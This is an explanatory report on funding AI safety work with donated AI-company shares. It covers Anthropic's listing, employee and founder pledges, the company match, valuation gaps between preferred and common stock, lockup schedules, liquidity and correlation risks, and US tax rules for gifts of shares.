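# Funding AI safety with AI-company shares: valuation, liquidity and correlation risks

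## How AI-company shares came to fund AI safety work

AI safety work covers research, policy analysis and outside testing meant to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Nonprofits do much of this work and depend on grants. Their largest funder so far has been Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a way for Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, to give away a Facebook fortune. Much of the new money safety groups hope for would come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic is a frontier lab, a company that develops the most capable AI models, and it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its founders and employees have promised large parts of their shares to charity, and the company has promised more on top.

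Equity-based giving means donating company shares instead of cash. The term covers shares the donor has promised, still holds or has already handed over. A nonprofit can't pay its researchers in Anthropic stock, so someone has to sell the shares first, and their value can change a lot before then.

### From an employee's pay to a safety group's account

An engineer at Anthropic might receive part of their pay as equity. Companies usually grant equity as restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares later, or as options, which are rights to buy shares at a price fixed in advance. The grant must first vest, which normally requires the engineer to stay at the company for a set time. In this example, one restricted stock unit has vested and the engineer now owns one share.

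Until this year that share was hard to sell. A private company's stock has no public market, so employees depend on events such as a tender offer, in which holders may sell a limited amount at a set price. Anthropic opened one in February 2026 for up to $6 billion of shares, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* The listing created a public market, but most employees can't sell there for some months yet because of a lockup, a contract that bars existing holders from selling, and often from giving away, their shares for a period after a listing.

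The engineer pledges the share to charity under the company's donation programme. Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-tenured staff and one for each one pledged by newer staff, according to plan documents filed with the listing papers and cited in Canelakes (2026), *'Voluntary, revocable'*. A longer-tenured engineer who gives one share therefore sends four to charity, worth about $351 at the 23 November closing price of $87.64.

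Anthropic pays its match in stock, so the cost falls on the other shareholders, whose stakes shrink slightly. Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, reported that the company had shown prospective investors a non-cash expense for its giving. The matching shares are Class N. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it lists, Class N shares have no vote but otherwise carry the same rights as the Class A shares that trade on Nasdaq, and they generally become Class A when the holder sells to an unaffiliated buyer. A charity that sells them should therefore get the Class A price or close to it.

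Many employees will give their shares to a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity to which the donor gives irrevocably and from which the donor later recommends grants. Very rich donors sometimes set up a private foundation instead, a charity that one donor or family usually funds and that must pay out about 5% of its assets a year under US law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has already moved 4.6 million shares into donor-advised funds, according to *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He no longer owns them but still votes them by proxy. They were worth about $400 million at the 23 November price.

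Once the lockup allows, the charity that runs the account sells the engineer's four shares and holds the cash or invests it elsewhere. The engineer then recommends a grant to a group such as one that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the charity sends the money. Donor-advised funds have no annual payout requirement, as Canelakes points out, so money can sit in one for years after the donor has given it away.

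### The size of each channel at Anthropic

The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund is the largest pool for which Anthropic has already set shares aside. It holds 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company on a fully diluted count (one that includes shares promised but not yet issued). They were worth about $74 billion on 23 November. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the $83 listing price, which would put the next addition at about $124.50 a share. The fund is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, not a charity. Anthropic chose that form so it could switch between kinds of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits or direct payments to groups of people. It has published no timetable for payouts.

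TechCrunch put employees' pledges at about $23 billion and the company's match at about $53 billion, both at a share price of $95. The match is around 2.3 times the pledges, so if the only ratios are three-for-one and one-for-one, roughly two thirds of the pledged stock must qualify for the higher one. That fits a company whose early hires hold most of the employee wealth. About half the staff take part, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). With some 5,300 employees, that comes to nearly $9 million of pledged stock per participant, though individual pledges probably vary enormously and former employees may account for some of the total.

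Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Together they hold about 1.69 billion shares, roughly a tenth of the company, so the pledges cover about 1.35 billion shares. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, valued those shares at $112 billion at the listing price. This is the largest figure of all, but also the least certain, because the company itself describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable.

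It has also been a moving number. In March, when investors had last valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer put the founders' promise at $37.8 billion. In October Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, arrived at $79.4 billion, using the price from a private funding round in the spring. A month later it was $112 billion. The founders had promised nothing new in that time. (The March figure rested on an outside guess at their stakes, which turned out too high, so the rise in price was even steeper than the three totals suggest.)

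The four pools total about 3 billion shares, or nearly 18% of the company. That is slightly less than the roughly 20% of its shares that Anthropic says will go to the public good.

### The OpenAI Foundation and the early investors

Like Anthropic, OpenAI has a charitable shareholder. When OpenAI turned itself into a for-profit company in October 2025, its original nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept a stake of about 26%. A tax filing that the New York Times obtained valued the foundation's holdings at $167 billion at the end of 2025, which makes it the largest charity in the United States by assets. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) divides this into $140.2 billion of equity in the company and $26.8 billion of rights to further shares. The value has almost certainly risen since.

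The foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or 0.025% of what it held at the end of that year. The comparison is a bit unfair, because it started the year with only $14 million on hand and the restructuring came in the autumn. Giving has since increased a lot. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) that the foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million. Those commitments are still only about 0.6% of its end-2025 holdings. Its priorities include disease research as well as the harms of AI development.

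Some early investors in Anthropic, including Moskovitz, were already funding safety work before the company was worth much. He and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally, a spokesperson told the New York Times. Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to causes including global health, animal welfare and AI safety. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a long-standing donor to AI safety groups, also made one of the first investments in Anthropic, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. For donors like these, Anthropic shares add to older wealth from other technology companies.

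### How much of it is for AI safety

Nobody knows. All of these pools serve many causes, and most of the donors have not said where their money will go.

There are decent reasons to expect safety groups to get some of this money. Many Anthropic employees have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to wherever they do the most good per dollar and has long treated AI risk as a priority. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, has written that many of its employees are "socially integrated into the AI safety community" and could become a major source of donations for outside reviewers of AI companies. Transformer, which Coefficient Giving funds, names several organisations that already advise large donors on AI safety and could handle the money, including Longview Philanthropy and the Astralis Foundation.

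But the same donors also care about malaria, animal welfare and elections. Pollard found that a charity that gives cash to poor households and another that funds research on wild animals were both preparing for Anthropic money. At least one co-founder plans to donate to a US government savings programme for children. Some safety groups will turn down part of the money. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Groups that campaign for a halt to AI development may find few donors among people who work in the industry.

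The Public Benefit Fund looks like the least promising pool for safety research. When Anthropic announced the fund, it said it keeps AI safety research inside the business because that work also has commercial value. The example it gave for the fund was helping workers disrupted by AI. The plans could change, and the company has promised more detail, but for now it would be a mistake to treat the fund's $74 billion as a safety budget.

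### From shares to grants

The engineer's share passed through a series of steps, and the same steps apply to a foundation with a billion of them. They fit in one line:

**money granted = shares × price × part that can be sold × part left after tax and discounts × part the donor releases**

The last three terms are fractions between zero and one, measured over a chosen period, usually a year. Multiplying the result by one more fraction, the share of grants that goes to AI safety, gives the money for that cause.

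Most published figures include only the first two terms. The best known is TechCrunch's estimate, on the day of the listing, of $156 billion for the Public Benefit Fund, the employees' pledges and the company's match, at about $95 a share. It left out the founders' promise. Canelakes recalculated the total as $144 billion at $87.64 a share and $136 billion at $83. The table splits those totals by channel, assuming the number of shares stays the same, and adds the founders for comparison.

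| Channel | Shares (millions) | At $95 | At $87.64 | At $83 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 | $80bn | $74bn | $70bn |
| Employee pledges | about 240 | $23bn | $21bn | $20bn |
| Company match | about 560 | $53bn | $49bn | $46bn |
| **TechCrunch's total** | **about 1,640** | **$156bn** | **$144bn** | **$136bn** |
| Founders' promise (not in the total) | about 1,350 | $128bn | $118bn | $112bn |

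Each $1 change in the share price changes the value of the promised donations by about $1.6 billion. The stock moved by more than $30 in its first three days of trading, a swing of about $49 billion in promised donations. That is several times what Coefficient Giving has directed in its history.

The later terms can reduce the number far more than that. The employees' pledges and the match together come to about 800 million shares, worth $70 billion at $87.64 each. Suppose that in some year holders can sell a quarter of them, 95% of the value is left after tax and discounts, and donors grant a tenth of the proceeds. These fractions are invented for illustration, and real ones could be much higher or lower. Grants that year would come to about $1.7 billion. If a fifth of that went to AI safety, safety groups would receive a little over $330 million, which is a lot of money for the field but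 less than half a percent of the $70 billion.

Valuation risk is the risk that the shares turn out to be worth less than the donor or the grantee assumed. Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation at listing is the price of one share multiplied by the total number of shares. This treats every share as worth the same, but a donor's block may not sell at that price.

Liquidity is how quickly an asset can be sold for cash without a large drop in its price. Liquidity risk mainly affects the third term, because a lockup can keep the fraction at zero however high the price goes. It also affects the fourth, because a holder who must sell quickly, or whose buyer can't freely resell the shares, has to accept a discount.

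To see correlation risk, one has to write out the line for each funder and add the results. If one funder's price term falls while another's holds, a safety group can turn to the second funder. But Anthropic's employees, the OpenAI Foundation and the early investors all hold shares in the same industry, so their price terms may fall in the same month and for the same reason. Different terms within one funder's line can also fall together. In the example above, halving the share price cuts the year's grants from $1.7 billion to about $830 million. If donors then feel poorer and release a twentieth of the proceeds instead of a tenth, grants drop to around $420 million.

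## What a private AI-company share is worth

A share in a private AI company has several prices at once, and they can be far apart. Anthropic shares now have a public price, but before the listing they had about five. In May 2026, investors bought into Anthropic at a valuation of $965 billion, while Augment, a platform for trading private shares, put the company at about $1.4 trillion in its rankings for the same quarter.

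### Five prices for one company

A startup's headline valuation comes from its latest funding round, in which it sells new shares to investors. These are usually preferred shares, which carry protections that employees' common shares lack, but the valuation applies their price to every share.

Even a single round can have several share prices. Forge's *Anthropic stock*, a page from another marketplace for private shares, lists shares that Anthropic issued on 28 May at $589.01, $50.48 and $20.93. The two lower prices match those of earlier rounds, so they probably belong to older investments that converted into shares on terms agreed at the time. The $965 billion headline valuation is based on the $589.01 price.

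Employees more often see the 409A valuation, named after a section of the US tax code. An outside appraiser estimates what a common share is worth, and the company uses that estimate as the minimum exercise price for new stock options. A low estimate suits almost everyone because it lets employees buy shares for less later.

A tender offer has its own price, which the company settles with the buyers. Then there are quotes from secondary markets, where existing holders sell to outside investors. Sellers of Anthropic stock needed the company's approval, according to Nasdaq Private Market's *Anthropic Stock*, and the site's own price estimate mixed market activity with published valuations and other data. It stood at $88.55 on 3 November. Anthropic listed at $83 some two weeks later, so the estimate was about 7% too high, which is pretty good. (The company had already filed its prospectus by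 then, which must have helped.)

The fifth price is the qualified appraisal, an independent valuation that US tax law requires for large gifts of shares with no public market. A higher appraisal gives the donor a larger deduction. An employee might therefore want a low valuation when the company grants them options and a high one a month later, when they donate shares.

A donor can pledge a number of shares without using any of these prices. Newspapers normally value the pledge at the price from the latest funding round, or at the stock market price after a listing. The donor's tax deduction is based on the qualified appraisal while the company is private and, with exceptions for restricted shares, on the market price once it is public. A grant budget should use neither figure, because the charity can only grant what it gets for the shares on the day it sells them, and nobody knows that amount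 when the donor makes the pledge.

### Why the headline overstates an employee's share

*Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2017) examines the gap in value between preferred and common shares. One of its examples is the payments company Square, which sold 9.7 million preferred shares at $15.46 each in October 2014. Multiplying that price by all 388 million of Square's shares, including options, gave a headline valuation of $6 billion.

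But the new investors' shares came with protections that employees' common shares lacked. If someone acquired Square, the investors would get back at least $15.46 per share before any other shareholder got anything. If Square went public below $18.56 a share, they would get enough extra shares to make up the difference. Square went public thirteen months later at $9. The investors received $93 million in extra shares, while employees still had common shares worth $9 each. An employee who had pledged 1,000 common shares in 2014 and told a charity to expect $15,460 would have had $9,000 to give.

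To find out how typical this was, Gornall and Strebulaev looked for US companies founded after 1994 that had raised venture capital at a valuation above $1 billion. They found 156 and obtained usable documents for 135. Lawyers and law students read the companies' charters and recorded what each class of share would receive in a sale, a failure or a public listing. The researchers assumed that a company's value moves randomly, with 90% volatility a year, until an exit that comes after four years on average. They calculated what each class of share would receive in each possible outcome. They then solved for the company value at which the newest investors' shares, including their protections, were worth what those investors had paid, and used it to derive the value of a common share.

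In the version that Gornall and Strebulaev published in 2020, headline valuations averaged 48% above fair value. For common shares, the average was 56%, so a common share was worth roughly 64 cents per dollar of the round price. At fair value, 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion.

The gap between headline valuation and fair value can also grow when a company is in trouble, because investors then ask for more protection. In August 2008, after several failed launches, SpaceX sold shares with a promise that buyers would get twice their money back if someone acquired the company. Its headline valuation rose 36% from the previous round, so a donor tracking only that figure would have thought their pledge was growing, but the researchers estimate that SpaceX's fair value had fallen 67%.

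This probably applied less to Anthropic than the averages suggest. Forge lists simple terms for Anthropic's preferred shares. In a sale, holders could claim their purchase price back or convert to common shares, but not both. In an early draft, Gornall and Strebulaev modeled an imaginary company with similarly simple terms and found that the price investors paid in a funding round was 28% above the value of a common share. They estimated that Uber's headline valuation was only 12% too high. By Forge's count, Anthropic's investors had put in about $118 billion, against a valuation of $965 billion, so their right to be repaid first would have cost employees a lot only if the company's value had fallen very far.

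The estimates also depend on how likely companies are to go public. In a large public listing, preferred shares normally convert into common shares and lose most of their protections. The draft's median overvaluation was 37%. It fell to 23% when the researchers assumed that nearly every company would go public, and rose to 48% when they assumed that only companies worth over $1 billion would. Anthropic was a very likely candidate for a listing for most of 2026, which is another reason to use a low estimate.

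All these figures are also as of the day of the funding round. If a company grows fast enough, its last headline valuation can be too low within weeks. If Augment's estimate was even roughly right, an Anthropic employee who used the May valuation in July undervalued their shares, however much the investors' special rights were worth.

Anthropic's shares have had a public market price since the company listed, but OpenAI's still do not. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, traces OpenAI's $852 billion valuation of March 2026 to a sale of preferred shares and warns that applying their price to every share can overstate the total. Peterson adds that some investors also sell computing power to the AI companies. These investors may profit from both the sales and the shares, so they could reasonably pay more for the shares than a charity would. This matters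 when valuing the OpenAI Foundation's stake.

An appraiser who corrects for all this can end up undervaluing the shares. Gornall and Strebulaev say accuracy is a low priority in 409A valuations, which commonly use assumptions that lower the value and so reduce tax. Square's appraisals assumed volatility of 44% to 47%, about half the researchers' figure. A 409A valuation is therefore a poor guide to what a charity will eventually receive, even though it is the only official estimate of a common share's value that most employees see.

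### What a lockup takes off the value

Most people would pay less for a share they can't sell for six months than for one they can sell today. Appraisers call the difference a marketability discount. It applies to listed shares under a lockup as well as to private ones.

A common way to estimate the discount for a locked share is the protective-put method. A put option is the right to sell a share at a fixed price on a later date. A put that guaranteed today's price on the day the lockup ends would protect the holder from any fall in between, so the appraiser takes the cost of that put as the discount.

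Take a $100 share with a six-month lockup, 70% annual volatility and 4% interest. The standard Black–Scholes formula for the put is:

**put = K × e^(−rT) × N(−d₂) − S × N(−d₁)**

S is today's price and K the guaranteed price, both $100. T is half a year, r is the interest rate, and N(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable comes out below x. The other two terms, with σ for volatility, are:

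**d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2) × T] / (σ√T) = 0.288**

**d₂ = d₁ − σ√T = −0.207**

The put then costs $98.02 × 0.582 − $100 × 0.387, or about $18. On this method the locked share is worth about $82.

That is only a rough guide, partly because the volatility has to be guessed. The put costs $13 at 50% volatility and $24 at 90%, and a company that listed last month has almost no trading record on which to base an estimate.

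The method also tends to overstate what an ordinary holder loses by being unable to sell, because a put gives the holder more than the freedom to sell does. Someone with a share and a put keeps every gain above $100 and bears no loss below it, while someone who is free to sell can take $100 now only by giving up later gains. A donor who never meant to sell in those six months loses nothing from the restriction. However, an employee with nearly all their savings in one company might accept an even bigger discount than the method implies to get out.

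A charity shouldn't read the $18 as a forecast, because the charity will sell at the market price when the lockup ends, and nothing in the calculation implies that this price will be 18% lower. The same assumptions give roughly a two-in-three chance that the share ends up between $55 and $148, and a charity that expects locked shares should plan for a range about that wide. If it takes 18% off today's price and treats the rest as safe, it will be unprepared for a much larger fall.

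For a private company, the marketability discount comes on top of the gap between preferred and common shares. When Gornall and Strebulaev added an annual illiquidity penalty of up to 2%, their median overvaluation fell only from 37% to 34%, because illiquidity lowers the value of both kinds of share. The two discounts multiply. If the round price is $100, the study's average gap brings a common share to $64, and an 18% marketability discount then brings it to about $52. An appraiser could therefore defend a figure near half the headline price without unusual assumptions, though the gap between preferred and common shares should be smaller for a company with terms as plain as Anthropic's.

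### Anthropic's price from March 2025 to the listing

Anthropic's headline valuation rose about 24-fold in twenty months, but its share price rose only about 15-fold. The table uses Forge's figures for the private rounds. Anthropic's share counts imply a split of about ten for one between May and the listing, so the last column shows the pre-split prices divided by ten.

| Date | Headline valuation | Price per share at the time | Price adjusted for the split |
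| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | $61.5bn | $56.09 | $5.61 |
| September 2025 | $183bn | $140.97 | $14.10 |
| February 2026 | $380bn | $259.14 | $25.91 |
| May 2026 | $965bn | $589.01 | $58.90 |
| November 2026 (listing) | about $1.5tn | $83.00 | $83.00 |

From May to November, Anthropic's valuation rose by 55% but its share price rose by only 41%, because the company kept creating shares. Each private valuation includes the cash that investors had just put in, and the listing valuation is fully diluted (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026). The listing alone covered 1.127 billion shares, according to Anthropic (2026), and nearly all of them were new. Donors hold shares, not a fixed percentage of the company, so scaling up an old pledge by the growth in valuation overstates what it is worth.

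Peterson worked backwards from Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May to the revenue that would justify it. If investors want a 15% annual return and Anthropic eventually keeps a quarter of its revenue as free cash, it needs about $1.47 trillion of revenue in the tenth year. If investors accept 10% and Anthropic keeps 40%, it needs $386 billion. In the first case, about three quarters of the company's value comes from cash it would earn after the tenth year. The required revenue varies almost fourfold depending on two debatable assumptions, so this kind of analysis can't show whether the price was right.

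Anthropic's valuation could easily move with its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. PitchBook (2026), a firm that sells data on private companies, estimated that the $965 billion valuation required a gross margin of 40% to 50%, and put the margin at about 44% in the second quarter. In its model, a margin below 35% would reduce fair value by 70% to 81%. An 81% drop would bring it to about $183 billion, investors' valuation of Anthropic in September 2025. This is one firm's view, and investors later paid prices that valued the company at much more than $965 billion. Still, a nine-point fall in gross margin is plausible for a company that was losing billions of dollars a year in 2025.

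### Pledges in shares and pledges in dollars

Two hypothetical Anthropic employees made pledges of equal value in March 2025. One promised 100,000 shares (adjusted for later splits), which were then worth about $561,000, and the other promised $561,000.

By September the share pledge was worth $1.4 million, and at the listing price it was worth $8.3 million, nearly fifteen times as much as the dollar pledge, which was still worth $561,000. To pay the dollar pledge, the donor would have had to sell 100,000 shares in March 2025 but only about 6,800 at the listing, keeping some 93,000.

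Now suppose both donors make new pledges at the listing, when each owns 500,000 shares. One pledges 100,000 shares and the other pledges $8.3 million. If the price then halves, the share pledge is worth $4.15 million. The dollar pledge is still worth $8.3 million, but paying it takes 200,000 shares instead of 100,000. The donor who made it is less wealthy but is now giving away 40% of their shares instead of 20%, possibly without wanting to.

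If the price falls 93%, back to $5.61, the share pledge is worth $561,000 again. Meeting the dollar pledge would take almost 1.5 million shares, but the donor has only 500,000, worth $2.8 million. The charity can't get more than that from the shares, and it will get less if the donor wants to keep any or the pledge isn't legally binding. A dollar pledge therefore protects the charity from a moderate fall if the donor keeps their word. In a crash, the protection depends on the donor's other wealth, and many employees of a young company don't have much.

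Nearly all the giving promised at Anthropic is fixed in shares, while funders normally promise grants in dollars. A funder who promises dollars before selling the shares bears the full risk that the share price will fall in the meantime.

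## When shares can be turned into grant money

An Anthropic employee who pledged stock at the listing probably can't get the full value of that pledge to a grantee before March 2027. The co-founders may have to wait until November 2027 to sell most of their stock.

### Vesting and the company's consent

US startups commonly vest stock over four years, with nothing vesting in the first twelve months. On those terms, an engineer who joined in January 2026 would own a quarter of their stock grant by January 2027. If they had pledged the whole grant, the other three quarters of the pledge would depend on their staying in the job.

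Before the listing, Anthropic's board also had to approve every transfer of the company's stock. In a February notice about investment scams, Anthropic (2026) warned that any sale or transfer without board approval was void and that it would not recognise the buyer as a stockholder. A gift is also a transfer, so a charity that accepted shares without approval might not have owned them.

A private company can use this power to stop share donations. OpenAI refused for years to let its staff donate shares, and The Verge reported that it began allowing this only in November 2025. Until then, employees who wanted to give had to wait for a chance to sell their shares, then donate the cash, usually after tax. OpenAI is still private, so its staff need its permission, while Anthropic's staff mostly face the ordinary limits on newly listed stock.

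### What staff could sell before the listing

Anthropic bought back shares from its staff in 2025. Each person could sell up to 20% of their holdings, to a maximum of $2 million. That maximum limited anyone with more than $10 million of stock, so the largest potential donors could turn the smallest percentage of their shares into cash. Someone with $100 million of stock could sell only 2%.

The February 2026 tender offer was much larger, at up to $6 billion, and valued the company at about $350 billion. Sellers probably got about the same price per share as the investors who had just bought in at a $380 billion valuation, because the difference between the two valuations is roughly the cash those investors put in.

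Transformer reported that buyers were struggling to find willing sellers, and that many employees seemed to think the company was worth more than its valuation. So far those employees have been right. The share price had more than tripled by 24 November, when it closed at $81.91. Donation forecasts based on lockup dates could therefore be wrong, because holders who are free to sell may not want to.

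Donor-advised funds that already held Anthropic shares also needed a buyer and the board's approval. The post *Anthropic Donations: Guesses & Uncertainties* says these funds could sell only $250 million worth of shares, but that figure is unconfirmed. If it was a limit within the February tender, it was about 4% of the tender's total.

The listing gave the co-founders a chance to sell. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that the company was working on a plan to let existing holders sell some stock in the offering, and was considering longer lockups than usual. Each co-founder sold 3,378,378 shares at $83, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). Together they raised nearly $2 billion before tax by selling about 1.4% of their shares. They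 could give that money away today, and its value no longer depends on the stock.

### How long the lockup lasts

For most holders, the lockup lasts up to 180 days from the prospectus date of 18 November 2026, so until 17 May 2027 at the latest. According to Canelakes, it could end sooner, after Anthropic reports its first-quarter 2027 results. The co-founders' lockup lasts up to 365 days, or until some time after the third-quarter results if that comes first, though some of their shares may be released around day 180.

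Anthropic is releasing the shares in stages. The table compares each release with the 857 million shares traded on the first day. The release figures come from the MarketWatch article *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), whose author, the investor Michael Kramer, took them from the final prospectus.

| Date | Shares that come free (at most) | Compared with first-day trading |
| --- | --- | --- |
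| 19 November 2026 | 315 million | 37% |
| 15 December 2026 | 303 million | 35% |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million | 35% |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million | 41% |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million | 41% |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 annual results | 1.7 billion | 198% |

More shares follow roughly every two weeks after each earnings report, until all of them are free.

The November release let current and former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders sell some of their locked shares as soon as trading began. A draft of the prospectus capped the release at 10% of the group's locked shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). The release was larger than all the stock employees have pledged, about 240 million shares, but many employees probably wanted to keep the first cash for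 themselves.

The next four releases probably help outside investors more than staff. Pollard reported that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring. The three dates in January and February also fall between the end of the financial year and the annual results, when listed companies usually bar their staff from trading.

### Gifts, matched shares and shares already donated

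Pollard's report implies that the restrictions cover gifts as well as sales, at least for most employees' shares. Many lockup agreements make an exception for gifts if the recipient accepts the same restrictions. Even if Anthropic's agreement has such an exception, grantees wouldn't get money any sooner, because the charity couldn't sell the shares it received.

It is less clear how the lockup applies to the matched shares. They are Class N stock, most of which belongs to strategic business partners. The winter releases include Class N shares, so the class as a whole is not exempt, but Anthropic could have set separate terms for the match. A grantee should assume that the matched shares are released from the lockup no earlier than the employee's own.

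Shares that donors put into donor-advised funds before the listing are probably locked too. According to MarketWatch, the restrictions cover about 15.5 billion shares, including those that holders could still receive from options, stock units and convertible notes. That is roughly nine tenths of all shares outside the offering. Some of the restrictions are market standoff agreements, in which holders promise, when they first receive shares, not to sell them for a time after a listing. These promises normally bind anyone who receives the shares later, including a charity.

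This matters most for the 4.6 million shares that Dario Amodei has given to donor-advised funds. If the founders' terms still apply to those shares, the funds might be unable to sell some of them until November 2027, and the charities may have to wait a year to learn what the gift is worth.

### What happens to the price when locked shares come free

Kramer expects the releases to put downward pressure on the share price. By 2 February they could raise the number of shares available for trading from 1.127 billion to about 2.75 billion. The full lockup covers nearly fourteen times as many shares as the offering did. According to EconoTimes, Jack Selby, who runs the venture firm Copper Sky, warned that the end of insiders' lockups could contribute to a correction across the market.

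Past lockups suggest a smaller effect. *The Expiration of IPO Share Lockups* (Field and Hanka, 2001) studied 1,948 lockup agreements at US companies that listed between 1988 and 1997. Over the three days around the end of a lockup, the shares did about 1.5% worse than otherwise expected, and average trading volume rose by about 40% and stayed higher. It is a bit odd that prices fell at all, since investors had known the date for months and could have sold in advance.

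A 1.5% fall from $87.64 would be about $1.30 a share, or roughly $1 billion across the 800 million shares in the employees' pledges and the match. The stock's ordinary movements have cost much more than that; Anthropic's shares fell 8.5% on their second day of trading.

The effect could be bigger at Anthropic. Field and Hanka found larger falls at companies with venture capital backing, because venture investors sold more aggressively than executives did. Anthropic also sold only about 8% of its outstanding shares in the offering, so a lot of stock has yet to be released. On the other hand, it is spreading the releases over many dates, while a standard lockup releases all the shares at once.

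Individual cases differ widely from the average. Facebook's shares fell about 6% on the day its first lockup ended in August 2012. They rose more than 12% that November on the day a much larger block became eligible for sale.

The table's comparison with first-day trading makes the releases look easier to absorb than they are, because trading is usually much heavier on the first day than afterwards. If trading settled at a tenth of its first-day level, about 86 million shares would change hands each day. The release after the annual results would then equal about twenty days of trading, though many holders may keep their shares.

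Charitable sales would be manageable at that level. If donor-advised funds sold all 800 million pledged and matched shares over three months, they would sell nearly 13 million a day, or about 15% of daily trading. That would probably lower the price somewhat. Spreading the sales over a year would reduce the pressure on the price, but would expose the charities to the risk of a price fall for longer.

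### Trading windows and the donor-advised fund

Even after the lockup ends, listed companies typically let employees trade only during windows that open a day or two after quarterly results and close before the next quarter ends. Many apply the same windows to gifts. An employee who knows about an unannounced model or a large deal may have to wait even while a window is open. Someone who misses the spring window could easily wait three months for the next one.

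Once the employee donates the shares, the charity that sponsors the donor-advised fund decides when to sell them. Anthropic works with several such charities, including Daffy. Sponsors commonly sell listed stock soon after receiving it, though some may let a large account hold it longer. A grantee should ask which policy applies, because if the account still holds Anthropic stock, a donor who says they have $10 million to give may have only $7 million when the grant is due.

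The last step is the donor's recommendation, and no rule sets a deadline for it. Adam Nash, Daffy's chief executive, told Pollard that people working in AI are already giving and that this younger generation of donors will probably give faster than earlier ones. Daffy makes its money from donor-advised funds, which may make him more optimistic.

Historians and other observers of philanthropy are more cautious. Benjamin Soskis, a historian at the Urban Institute, thinks the sense of danger around AI should make these donors feel more urgency, but finds that few technology executives have given away most of their fortunes. David Callahan, who edits Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that the very rich often give little in the early years, partly because they are busy. Kumar Garg, who matches funders with scientific projects at Renaissance Philanthropy, told Pollard that spending charitable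 money well is hard in itself.

Many Anthropic employees may do better than that record, because they have already made pledges and some have spent years thinking about where to give. But a donor who is still running a research team may be too busy to compare twenty safety groups in the week the shares can first be sold, and will probably need an adviser or much more time.

### A timeline for one pledge

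Suppose a longer-tenured engineer has pledged 1,000 vested shares and Anthropic adds another 3,000. The 4,000 shares were worth about $328,000 at the 24 November close. In the fast case below, Anthropic publishes its annual results after the market closes on 25 February 2027, and the release that follows includes the engineer's shares. In the slow case, the lockup lasts the full 180 days and the engineer takes six months to choose a grantee. The results date and the processing times are assumptions.

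| Step | Fast case | Slow case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The pledged shares come free | 1 March 2027 | 17 May 2027 |
| The donor-advised fund receives them and the match | 8 March | 1 June |
| The fund has sold the shares and has the cash | 11 March | 15 June |
| The engineer recommends a grant | 11 March | 15 December |
| The grantee gets the money | 18 March 2027 | 22 December 2027 |

A safety group could receive a matched gift around mid-March at the earliest, and only if almost everything goes smoothly. A group that has to cover salaries in January should not count on this money, even if the donor is certain about giving it.

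The engineer could have funded a grantee sooner by selling some of the shares that came free on 19 November and donating the cash, which could have arrived before the end of that month. But Anthropic matches gifts of equity, so the engineer would apparently have lost the match, and the grantee would have received at most a quarter as much at the same share price. The matched gift would leave the grantee with less money only if the share price fell by more than 75% by March. For a newer employee, whose match is one-for-one, the price would have to fall by more than half.

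## US tax and legal rules for giving company shares

An early Anthropic employee in California who sells shares and donates the cash may lose about 37% of the money to tax. Donating the shares directly avoids that tax and usually also earns a bigger deduction. How much the donor benefits depends mostly on the kind of charity and whether the shares trade freely on the day of the gift.

### What a donor can deduct

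US taxpayers who itemise their deductions can deduct charitable gifts from their taxable income. According to the IRS's *Publication 526, Charitable Contributions* (2025), someone who gives a public charity shares they have held for more than a year can generally deduct the shares' full market value. Neither the donor nor the charity pays tax on the gain, even when the charity sells the shares. If the donor has held the shares for a year or less, they can generally deduct only the cost basis, which is the amount the tax rules treat them as having paid for the shares.

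A gift to a donor-advised fund counts as a gift to a public charity, because a public charity owns the account. Gifts to most private foundations get less favorable tax treatment. A donor who gives such a foundation shares in a private company can deduct only the cost basis, which for a founder may be close to nothing. The donor can deduct the market value only if price quotations for the shares are readily available on an established securities market on the day of the gift. Even then, the market-value deduction stops once the donor and their family have given foundations more than 10% of the company.

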